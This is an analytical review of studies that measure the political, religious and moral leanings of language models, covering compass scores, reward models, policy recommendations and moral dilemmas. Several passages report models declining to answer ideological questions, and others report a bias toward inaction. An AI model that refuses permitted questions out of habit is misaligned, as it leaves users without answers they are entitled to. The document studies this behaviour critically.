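Debevc and colleagues found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. The larger economic weights make up for the smaller number of questions, since 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 both come to about 20, the full length of an axis. The larger weights therefore don't make a model with consistently left-wing views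 look more extreme on economics than on social questions.

The economic score is less precise than the social score. If a respondent picks answers at random, the variance of the economic score is 3.91, against 1.54 for the social score. Assuming a roughly bell-shaped distribution, such a respondent would typically land about 1.6 points from the economic centre and 1.0 from the social centre. Guessing could therefore produce the 0.87 that Feng and colleagues found on economics, although they averaged several responses to each statement, which reduces the noise. The newer results are also too imprecise for fine comparisons. GPT-5.2's two scores are 0.38 points apart, and changing a single economic answer could reverse their order.

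The economic and social axes also differ in the direction of their statements. Agreement is the left-wing answer to nine economic statements and the right-wing answer to the other nine, so a model that always agrees or always disagrees scores in the economic centre. The social statements are split 12 to 31. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model which always picks "strongly disagree" scores zero on economics but lands 4.36 points from the social centre. A model that ignores the content of the statements can therefore look moderate on economics and opinionated on social issues, which is also the pattern that Feng and colleagues reported. Their averages can't show whether this happened with the older models. But a fixed habit of agreeing or disagreeing can't explain the newer models' economic scores, because it can't produce a score of −5.6.

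Equal scores on the Political Compass's economic and social axes don't mean equal distance from public opinion. The test dates from 2001, and its zero point isn't the average view of any population. A model earns libertarian points on the social axis by rejecting statements about racial superiority and the advantages of a one-party state, as most conservatives would, so part of a "progressive" social score may come from views that people across the spectrum share. The test can show that newer models lean left on economics, but it can't show whether their economic or social views are further from public opinion.

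### Looking at the answers one by one

Debevc and colleagues also counted how many of a model's answers were left-wing or libertarian, regardless of their weight. They adjusted the count so that random answering, or always choosing the same option, gives 50 percent on either axis. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. The largest Gemma model gave the left-wing answer to 71 percent of the economic statements and the libertarian answer to 70 percent of the social ones. The figures for the largest Qwen model were 67 and 69 percent. The two axes differed by no more than four points in any of the eight models.

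About three in ten answers still went the other way on both the economic and social axes, so the lean in these models is a tendency across many statements, not a uniform position. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 50 percent on both axes, which means it sits at the center of the compass because it showed no measurable lean.

When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its answers became less extreme but mostly stayed on the same side. The share of "strongly" answers fell from 61 to 21 percent on economic questions and from 57 to 26 percent on social questions. The share of left-wing economic answers fell only from 71 to 64 percent, and the share of libertarian answers on social questions barely changed.

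One experiment that separated the economic and social axes asked models to answer as an authoritarian left-winger. The seven larger models gave the left-wing answer to 74 percent of economic statements on average, but the authoritarian answer to only 48 percent of social ones. One of them rejected "an eye for an eye" by arguing for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. The largest Gemma model gave authoritarian answers 81 percent of the time in the role of an authoritarian right-winger, so the models' failure was specific to combining left-wing economics with authoritarian social views.

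### Reward models and the exception for taxes

Questionnaires record how a finished model answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues studied reward models, whose scores help shape those answers during training, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic in a similar style and length. A pair on the minimum wage might set the needs of low-paid workers against the risk of job losses. A reward model with no political lean should give the two sides about the same score on average.

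The researchers first tested three publicly available reward models, trained on people's judgements of which answers are better. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The gap was widest for the largest model, although the three also differed in their training data.

People's judgements may contain political preferences, so Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims about people and things on Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 simple true and false statements written by language models. They removed the political examples they found, which made up about 2 percent of one collection and less than 1 percent of the others. They trained base models of three sizes on each collection, and 11 of the 12 resulting reward models scored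 the left-leaning statements higher.

To find out which topics produced the lean, the researchers fitted a regression. In simplified form, the score of a statement is

score = model effect + topic effect + *R* × (*b* + *t*)

where *R* is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one, *b* is the baseline effect of leaning right, and *t* is the adjustment for the topic. The baseline was −0.516 for the ordinary reward models and −0.050 for the "truthful" ones. The advantage of the right-leaning side on a topic is *b* + *t*. On immigration, for instance, the adjustment for the ordinary models is +0.167, which looks like a lean to the right, but the sum is −0.35, a lean to the left.

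The table gives these sums for nine topics. A positive number means the right-leaning statement scores higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the order of topics can be compared between them.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | "Truthful" reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
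| Income inequality | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |

Taxation is the only one of these topics on which right-leaning statements score higher in both columns, but the lead is small. For the ordinary models it is +0.13, which is less than the standard error of the tax adjustment (0.18), so these models may score the two sides of tax debates about equally.

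The pattern for taxation doesn't hold for the other economic topics. The ordinary reward models favoured the left-leaning side on the minimum wage and healthcare by about as much as on LGBTQ+ rights. The "truthful" models leaned furthest left on labour unions, an economic topic, and furthest right on the death penalty, a social one. These results support treating taxation as an exception, but not drawing a general contrast between economic and social policy.

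### Models choosing among their own articles

The best evidence for a split comes from *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven small open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Each model wrote a Democratic article and a Republican one on each of 1,000 political topics. It also wrote two articles for each of 1,048 economic news headlines, one as a socialist journalist and one as a capitalist journalist. The researchers then showed each model its own articles in random order, without saying how they were produced, and asked which it preferred. Another version of the test added a neutral article.

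The table shows the average across the seven models, in percent.

| Test | Democratic or socialist | Republican or capitalist | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, two articles | 63 | 37 | – |
| Politics, three articles | 46 | 20 | 35 |
| Economics, two articles | 53 | 47 | – |
| Economics, three articles | 34 | 32 | 34 |

All seven models preferred the Democratic article more often than the Republican one. On economics, four slightly preferred the capitalist article and three the socialist one. Qwen and GLM, both developed in China, preferred the socialist article most strongly. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that adding a neutral article hardly changes the models' political preference, but on economics it splits their preferences about evenly among the three articles.

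The averages support only part of this. Models chose the neutral article about a third of the time on both politics and economics, as they would by picking at random, so they didn't favor neutrality more on economics. Otherwise, they chose Democratic articles more than twice as often as Republican ones on politics, but chose the two sides about equally on economics.

Even that difference is hard to interpret, because the two tests offer different kinds of alternatives. Many Democrats want higher minimum wages and public healthcare within a market economy. A model with the same views could easily prefer the capitalist article to the socialist one and still be left-wing by American standards. The Democratic preference is also partly a preference on economic questions, since the political topics include healthcare, infrastructure and economic policy, and only 40 of the 1,000 are about social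 justice and civil rights.

Some of the economic articles may also have been too similar for the choice between them to show much about political preference. One headline, "How to Focus in a Manic Market", isn't about any policy. When human readers tried to identify the viewpoint a model had written from, they were right 75 percent of the time overall but only 63 percent for Gemma's articles.

### Policy recommendations

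Left-wing economic views are much easier to find when researchers ask models for concrete proposals. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked 24 models for European Union policy recommendations, 30 times on each of 20 topics, which produced 14,400 texts. More than 80 percent contained left-leaning proposals, and the results for the United Kingdom were similar. The examples he quotes include rent control, higher minimum wages, progressive taxation and more immigration. On housing, most chat models emphasised social housing and rent control, while a model Rozado had trained to be right-wing emphasised developers and new construction.

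The British examples cover both economic issues (higher taxes and benefits) and identity issues (mandatory diversity training and quotas for underrepresented groups). In his 2025 study, Rozado found a similar lean in recommendations for the United States.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, but Rozado doesn't report what share of the texts backed each policy, so the quoted examples show that models recommend rent control but not how often. The request may also favour the left. One reader commented under Rozado's article that texts that begin by recommending what governments should do come mostly from charities, academics and newspaper columnists, and rarely from libertarians. A prompt that asks for government action may therefore produce more interventionist text than a question about whether the government should act at all.

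Tests that use other methods avoid that problem and still show a left-wing economic lean. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment, in which respondents evaluate policies that differ in several features so that researchers can work out which features matter most. The models considered economic trade-offs but tended to put employment first. GPT-5.5's answers on taxes and health insurance in the Washington Post test also leaned left, even though the questions didn't ask it to design a policy.

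### Where "economics" is too broad

Studies disagree partly because "economics" covers issues on which the same model can lean by very different amounts. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, measured this with questions of fact. They collected 10,490 causal findings from leading economics and finance journals and selected 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, supporters of intervention may expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while supporters of free markets expect it to reduce hiring. They then asked twenty models to predict what each original study had found.

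The main comparison uses the 878 findings that supported either the interventionist or the market expectation. Models were right 70.3 percent of the time on findings that supported the interventionist expectation and 59.8 percent on those that supported the market one, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. Matching questions by topic and difficulty reduced the gap to 9.5 points. The gap was in the same direction for 17 of the 20 models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on findings that supported the market expectation.

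The gap was 20.2 points for healthcare and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 for international trade. A test with many questions on public insurance could therefore show a strong economic lean in a model that would show almost none on a test about trade.

A gap in accuracy doesn't establish a stance on an issue, however. Of the 878 findings, 57.7 percent supported the interventionist side, as did 59.5 percent of the models' predictions, excluding those that fitted neither side. A model that had learned which kind of result is more common in economics journals would do better on interventionist findings without favouring intervention. Matching the questions by difficulty doesn't rule this out.

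The next table collects the evidence on eight issues. The dates are approximate and refer to the models, which are often older than the studies.

| Issue | Direction | Source | Models from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Left on progressive taxation and taxing the wealthy | Rozado; Washington Post test | 2024; 2026 |
| Taxes | Even or slightly right on tax questions in general | Fulay and colleagues (reward models) | 2023 |
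| Spending | Left: for a larger welfare state, against tight limits | *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* | 2023–2025 |
| Healthcare | Left | Fulay and colleagues (ordinary reward models); Washington Post test | 2023; 2026 |
| Wages | Left: for higher minimum wages | Rozado; Fulay and colleagues (ordinary reward models) | 2024; 2023 |
| Immigration | No consistent preference in older models | Ceron and colleagues | 2022–2023 |
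| Immigration | Mostly left in newer ones | Rozado; *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* | 2023–2025 |
| Policing | Right on law and order in older models, very weak in newer ones | Ceron and colleagues; *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* | 2022–2023; 2023–2025 |
| Gender | Left on gender diversity and inclusive language | IssueBench | 2024–2025 |
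| Gender | Right on trans rights in Grok 4.3 | Washington Post test | 2026 |
| Race | Left, on thin evidence: for quotas and diversity training | Rozado | 2024 |

Even "taxes" may be too broad a label. The left-wing results come from proposals to tax the rich more heavily, which concern who should pay. The statements that Fulay and colleagues used also cover tax policy more generally, including how much people should pay overall. A model's answers can favour a wealth tax and still be sympathetic to the argument that high taxes discourage work and investment, so a useful profile would record the two stances separately.

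## Religion, abortion and moral dilemmas

Questions about religion, abortion and moral dilemmas often concern what is right, while questions about taxes and wages mostly concern what a government should do. People tend to call language models cautious or mainstream on these moral questions, but the two words mean different things. A mainstream answer is one that most people in a benchmark group would give, so identifying one requires data on those people. A cautious answer avoids commitment, and it can be far from the mainstream, since few people who are asked whether abortion is wrong reply with a balanced essay.

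### Four kinds of caution

The table shows four cautious replies to the question "Is abortion morally wrong?", the label each would probably receive under the IssueBench rules, and each reply's score on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), with refusals scored as 0.

| Behaviour | Reply | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle position | Abortion is acceptable early in pregnancy but usually wrong later | Neutral or ambivalent | 0 |
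| Both sides presented | Gives the case for the foetus's right to life and the case for the woman's right to decide, without a conclusion | Neutral or ambivalent | 0 |
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the question | Refusal | 0 |
| Silence about a consideration | Weighs health, money and family circumstances, but never mentions religion or the moral status of the foetus | Neutral or ambivalent | 0 |

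All four replies get the same score, and the labels distinguish only the refusal from the others. But the middle position is a real opinion, which committed people on either side would reject. The two-sided reply leaves the decision to the reader but, unlike the refusal, presents both sides of the question.

Silence is the hardest of the four to detect, because a label describes only what a text contains. Silence can also accompany any stance. A text can firmly support abortion rights without mentioning the foetus, or firmly oppose them without mentioning the woman's health. To measure silence, researchers have to decide beforehand which considerations a good answer would include, and that decision is open to dispute.

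### Counting non-answers separately

Any position a researcher gives refusals on a left-right scale affects the result. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, avoid this problem by analysing non-answers before political positions. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues, such as welfare, gun rights and immigration, and collected 105 open-ended replies to each statement from each of six models. Two were ordinary models, ChatGPT 3.5 and a small version of Llama 3.2, and the other four were copies of these that the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another language model sorted every reply into one of four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

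The analysis uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods, common in educational testing, that estimate the properties of the questions and of the respondents together. In the first stage, the probability that a model gives no answer to statement *i* is

P(no answer) = exp(*α*ᵢ(*θ* − *β*ᵢ)) / (1 + exp(*α*ᵢ(*θ* − *β*ᵢ)))

Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to avoid answering, *β*ᵢ is the level of that tendency at which the model is equally likely to answer the statement or not, and *α*ᵢ is how sharply the statement separates evasive models from forthcoming ones. If *α*ᵢ is 1 and *θ* exceeds *β*ᵢ by 2, the probability of a non-answer is 0.88. The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a misprint, because the formula would then give values outside the range from 0 to 1. The second stage excludes the non-answers and estimates the model's left-right position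 from how much it agrees or disagrees in the remaining replies.

ChatGPT 3.5 gave no answer 92.55 percent of the time, and the small Llama gave none 55.02 percent of the time. The four politically trained copies gave no answer between 0.42 and 12.56 percent of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models mostly avoid ideological questions and are less biased than earlier studies claimed.

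The evidence for avoidance is much stronger than the evidence for a lack of bias. Only about 820 of ChatGPT's 11,025 replies took a position, and a model that rarely takes a position can still lean one way when it does. The sorting scheme had no category for a balanced reply, so an essay that gave both sides probably counted as a non-answer, like an outright refusal. Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot study, and both ordinary models were small or outdated by 2026.

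The two-stage method is still useful for moral questions. Suppose a model is asked 100 times whether abortion should be legal, and it refuses to answer 90 times, says yes 9 times and says no once. Its net stance across all replies is (9 − 1) / 100 = +0.08, which looks neutral. Without the refusals, it is (9 − 1) / 10 = +0.80, which looks strongly liberal. Neither number is adequate alone, but the 90 percent refusal rate and the net stance of +0.80 among the other replies together describe the model well.

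### Religion in opinion surveys

The idea that liberal-sounding models are more conservative on religion comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they compared the probability that a model assigned to each option with the share of survey respondents who chose it.

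Their measure of agreement takes account of the order of the options:

alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of options, and *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps answers must move along the list of options to turn the model's distribution into the human one. Suppose there are four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next option, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, while one that always chooses "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. Santurkar and colleagues assigned a final hedging option, such as "Neither", the average value of the other options and excluded refusals. Refusals were rare in this format, with rates as low as 1 or 2 percent.

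Across all questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early instruction-tuned model, was closest to people who called themselves liberal. Its alignment was 0.721 with liberals, 0.683 with conservatives and 0.661 with the very conservative. On religious topics, however, this model and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, were closest to conservatives.

All nine models were a poor match for people who often attend religious services, and OpenAI's instruction-tuned models matched people without a religion relatively well. A model could be closest to conservatives on religious topics without answering like a devout person. For example, it could treat religion as good for society but differ from regular churchgoers on most other things. A model may also match its closest group only slightly better than another. For text-davinci-003, the overall gap between liberals and conservatives was only about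 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Santurkar and colleagues also calculated how often the group a model matched best overall was its best match on a given topic. Averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion, this happened 57.5% of the time for text-davinci-003 and 50.2% for text-davinci-002, so a model's best match overall was a poor guide to its best match on a particular topic.

OpenAI has since withdrawn both models. The evidence on newer models covers only whether they mention religion and how they answer questions about secular values, so it does not show whether current models are still closest to conservatives on religious topics.

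### Leaving religion out of everyday advice

A chatbot asked how to save a marriage after infidelity may recommend honesty, counselling and patience without mentioning prayer or a priest. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (May 2026), Wingate, Carty and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often this happens. They wanted questions that do not mention religion but that many people would draw on religion to answer.

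The researchers began with 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT and extracted about 1.2 million possible questions. One language model reduced these to about 4,500, another reduced those to about 1,100, and the researchers chose 205 by hand. They added 138 questions from Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources, for a total of 343. The questions include "How to practice forgiveness?", "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" and "What happens after we die?"

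The human baseline comes from 1,125 people in the United States, who each rated ten questions. They imagined each question coming up between two ordinary people and rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Average ratings were around 3, or "maybe". Participants who were more religious gave higher ratings, but non-religious participants also gave moderate ones.

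Wingate and colleagues then kept the 150 questions on which the models' behaviour and people's expectations differed most. They put each question once to 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the answers for any mention of religion, even in passing. On average, about 8.4% of answers mentioned it. Most models were near 10%, although Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often.

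The 0.084 figure depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They first kept only those where religion would very likely be an important or natural part of a strong answer, then favoured the ones with the largest mismatches. The questions were therefore picked partly because models fell short on them, and the rate for moral questions in general could be quite different. The full set of 343 questions gives a fairer result. Across that set, the correlation between human expectations and the models' mentions of religion was 0.257, so expectations accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in the models' behaviour.

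The baseline also measures what people expect rather than what they want. A person may expect religion to come up when two neighbours discuss grief and still not want it from a chatbot. "Maybe" also indicates only a weak expectation.

Some of the scoring is debatable. One question is "How old is the universe?", and the paper presents GPT-5.4's answer of 13.8 billion years as an example of omission. In another example, a user who has made many mistakes in the past year asks what to do. GPT-5.4's answer ends by suggesting "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". It received a 0, although a spiritual adviser arguably counts as a religious leader.

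The paper also contradicts itself about which topics models most often leave religion out of. Its abstract and discussion say that models mention religion more often on abstract topics, such as death and meaning, than on practical ones, such as grief and marriage. Its results section reports more mentions on grief and fewer on meaning and personal ethics. The claim that models treat religion as philosophy and not as practical help is unproven until someone resolves this discrepancy.

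Wingate and colleagues work mainly at religious universities, including Brigham Young and Notre Dame, and 26 of the 150 questions come from Latter-day Saint material. They say they do not regard the results as evidence of anti-religious bias. Their low threshold for counting a mention strengthens the finding, because a stricter rule would have produced even lower scores. The results suggest that current models seldom bring up religion in personal advice unless the user does, at least on questions like these. A test of issue stances would miss this, because an answer about coping with a loss doesn't take a side.

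### Secular values and self-expression

Cross-country surveys of values provide another way to place models. The Inglehart–Welzel map, based on the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, locates countries on two dimensions that a single social axis combines. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and political participation.

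*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten topics behind the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the priority given to material security, and the value placed on independence in children. Abortion and homosexuality belong to different dimensions, although American commentators usually group them together as "social issues". *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), which turns the survey items into everyday scenarios for models, classifies the belief that abortion is never justifiable as a traditional value and the same belief about homosexuality as a survival value.

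In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed them on the map with 107 countries and territories. All five leaned towards self-expression by similar amounts, but they varied more on the secular dimension. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4 Turbo as more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the world average, with no trend over time.

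This supports the view that models are reliably progressive on tolerance and less predictable on religion and traditional morality. But the "secular" and "traditional" models may differ less than those labels suggest. On the map, GPT-4o was 0.45 from Switzerland and GPT-4 Turbo was 0.28 from it, so the two models were at most 0.73 apart. By comparison, GPT-4o was 4.10 from Jordan.

The instructions also affect the results. Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being", or used a similar phrase, so they measured how the models portray a typical person rather than the models' default stances. GPT-4o's typical person had roughly the values of Finland. Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from Jordan reduced its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but telling it to answer as a Finn increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

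Because each dimension averages several answers, a model can score as secular if its answers place little importance on God and authority, regardless of its answer on abortion. Euthanasia is not among the ten topics. Tao and colleagues note that secular societies are more accepting of it, but a pattern among countries doesn't show how a model would answer.

Researchers have begun to use the survey with current models, but for other purposes. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts 101 of its questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models to test whether naming a country moves their answers closer to that country's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only one question, chosen from those on which countries' answers differ greatly in how secular they are. The researchers noted that models were more likely to refuse two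 other candidate questions. If researchers choose questions that models will answer, there will be the least evidence on the moral issues that models avoid most.

### Legal positions and moral judgements

Whether abortion should be legal and whether it is wrong are different questions, and people often answer them differently. One person may think abortion is usually wrong but oppose banning it, while another may see nothing wrong with it early in pregnancy and still want a legal time limit. A model can likewise give answers that favor legal abortion in a policy questionnaire and write neutral texts about the ethics of abortion, as the models in IssueBench did, without contradicting itself.

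Respondents to the World Values Survey rate how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, which is a moral question, while a voting quiz question about a ban is a legal one. If a model looks liberal on the quiz but lands near the middle on the survey, it may have changed its stance, or it may have answered two different questions. To find out which, a researcher would have to put both questions to the same model in the same format, and record refusals and two-sided answers separately.

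The distinction between whether an act is wrong and whether it should be legal matters less for the death penalty. With abortion or euthanasia, the law governs what private people and their doctors may do, so a person can disapprove of the act and still want to permit it. The state itself carries out executions, so a person who thinks they are always wrong has little reason to keep them legal. This may help explain why the IssueBench texts were one-sided on the ethics of the death penalty but not on the ethics of abortion. It can't be the whole explanation, because a writer could just as well present both sides on executions.

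A useful profile would need at least three entries on euthanasia: whether assisted dying should be legal, whether it is morally acceptable, and whether a doctor's act of ending a life differs from withdrawing treatment. The best-known experiments on models and moral dilemmas are also about the difference between acting and not acting.

### The preference for inaction and for "no"

People tend to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tests whether language models share this bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), describes the human comparison groups. A representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas, and two further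 studies had 474 and 491 participants. The last study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly.

In dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. Their bias toward inaction was also large in dilemmas about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when they could help by carrying on as before.

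Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models were biased towards the word "no". Researchers can detect this bias by asking about the same choice in opposite ways. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate needs help. "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?" offer the same two options, so a consistent respondent who says "no" to one will say "yes" to the other. If a model says "no" to the first question 70 percent of the time and "no" to the second 50 percent of the time, it chooses to leave the call in 30 percent of its answers to the first and 50 percent of its answers to the second. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

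A respondent who always favours the existing law can look conservative, and so can one who always answers "no". The table compares the two in a country where euthanasia is illegal and abortion is legal.

| Question | Always keeps the existing law | Always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Should the state legalise euthanasia? | No (conservative) | No (conservative) |
| Should euthanasia stay illegal? | Yes (conservative) | No (liberal) |
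| Should the state ban abortion? | No (liberal) | No (liberal) |
| Should abortion stay legal? | Yes (liberal) | No (conservative) |

One respondent might say "no" to every question and another might always favour the existing law, without either having a view on euthanasia or abortion. A questionnaire made up of liberal reforms, such as legalising euthanasia, would still class both as conservative, while one made up of proposed bans would class both as liberal. The same problem arises when researchers ask models to vote on referendums. Researchers can detect the first respondent by asking each question in both directions, but to detect the second they also need issues on which the law currently favours different sides.

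Answers to moral dilemmas can also be hard to interpret, because following the rule against killing usually means doing nothing. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. A respondent who refuses to push may be following a moral rule or may simply prefer not to act. *Beyond Trolleyology*, an article on how psychologists measure moral judgement, describes a version that separates the two. The man is already falling and would stop the trolley, but a bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. Following the moral rule now means acting, while serving the greater good means doing nothing. A respondent who would neither push the man nor grab his arm has favoured inaction in both versions.

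In end-of-life care, too, a model that favors inaction might advise against a lethal injection but accept the withdrawal of treatment. Many religious traditions make a similar distinction, so the model's advice could match theirs even if it used no religious or conservative premise.

The evidence for these habits has limits. *OMIT the Action* (2026) points out that the experiments by Cheung and colleagues used only 13 paired scenarios and few model families, and tested only the conflict between consequences and moral rules. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. A more recent comparison, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered. When a model declined to answer, the researchers told it to choose one of the options. This turns a refusal into a position and may overstate how willing the models are to decide.

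On some moral dilemmas, language models side with the majority without being moderate. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences were often more extreme than people's.

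Even agreement of this kind may depend on how the researcher formats the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that the way options were presented had distorted earlier results, and that models' judgements could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Researchers therefore need to vary the labels and order of the options, and ask each question in opposite ways, before they can attribute a model's answer to the moral content of a dilemma.

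## How many dimensions the answers need

A left-right score can replace an issue profile only if a model's position on each issue can be predicted accurately from its positions on the others. To test this, researchers estimate an axis from many answers, use it to predict the model's position on each issue, and check where the predictions fail.

### Testing one axis

The simplest one-axis model is

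position on issue *k* = (loading of issue *k* × place on the axis) + residual

Each respondent, whether a voter or a language model, has one place on the axis. Each issue has one loading, which measures how strongly positions on that issue follow the axis. The residual is the part of a position that the axis doesn't account for.

Suppose negative numbers are left-wing, and a language model's answers on many other issues put it at −1.

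| Issue | Loading | Predicted position | Observed position | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Policing | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 | +1.4 |

The axis's prediction for healthcare is nearly right, but on policing it predicts a left-wing position and the model takes a right-wing one. A real model, Mistral Large, showed a similar split when Aldahoul and colleagues compared it with American voters. Its answers were liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

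A researcher has to estimate the model's place on the axis from other issues. Using these two answers alone would give a best-fitting place of (0.9 × −1.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) / (0.9² + 0.6²), or about −0.44, with residuals of −0.71 on healthcare and +1.06 on policing. The model would look fairly moderate, and it would be much less obvious that policing is the exception.

A large residual doesn't prove that the answers need a second axis. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, argue that political scientists have often confused a lack of constraint with several dimensions. Suppose the models that are further right than predicted on policing are also further right than predicted on immigration and guns. A second axis, perhaps for public order, would help predict all three. But if the policing residuals are unrelated to those on any other issue, a second axis would only measure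 policing, and it would be simpler to report policing separately.

### Three ways to estimate an axis

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most among respondents, called the first principal component. When Aldahoul and colleagues applied the method to 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, this component explained 32 percent of the variation in the answers.

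That is far more than chance would produce, since each component would explain only about 2 percent if the 46 questions were unrelated. But the remaining 68 percent reflects other axes, opinions specific to one issue, and careless answers.

Even a perfect axis wouldn't explain all the variation in answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line, and many questions split it at evenly spaced points, one point per question. A voter's place then determines every answer, yet the first component explains only 6/π², about 61 percent, of the variation. This is because the method models answers as changing gradually along the axis, whereas these switch abruptly from "no" to "yes".

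Item response models allow for this. They model the probability of a conservative answer with the same S-shaped curve that Wachter and colleagues applied to non-answers. The probability rises with the respondent's position on the axis, and the steepness of the curve corresponds to the loading. Wachter and colleagues note that these models can also detect questions that work differently for different groups of respondents. If one company's language models answered a policing question more conservatively than other language models at the same position on the axis, the analysis would flag that question.

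Roll-call scaling, the third method, uses legislators' votes to place them on a map, where those who often vote together are close to each other. It can add a second dimension for votes that divide legislators in some other way. W-NOMINATE is the version widely used in studies of Congress.

All three methods estimate the weights from the answers. The owners of the Political Compass instead decided which statements count towards which axis and by how much, so the statements on one axis may not measure the same thing.

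### Fitting the axis on people or on models

An axis fitted to people's answers shows which opinions people tend to hold together. Aldahoul and colleagues included 41 language models in their analysis of the voter survey, but they have almost no influence on the result among 60,000 respondents. A model's residuals on this axis therefore show where it combines opinions in ways that are unusual for Americans.

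The answer to whether one axis is enough can reverse when the axis is fitted on models. Three invented models, including Model Y from the example above, illustrate this.

| Model | Healthcare | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Y | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Z | −1.0 | +0.9 |

Principal component analysis first subtracts the average answer to each question, which leaves −0.1, 0 and +0.1 on both issues. One component then explains all the variation, but on the voters' axis all three models would have a large residual on policing. The single component fully describes how the models differ but omits the unusual combination of answers they share.

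The number of dimensions needed also depends on which models are compared. Wachter and colleagues had trained four of their six models to be liberal or conservative, so the main difference among the six was bound to be between left and right.

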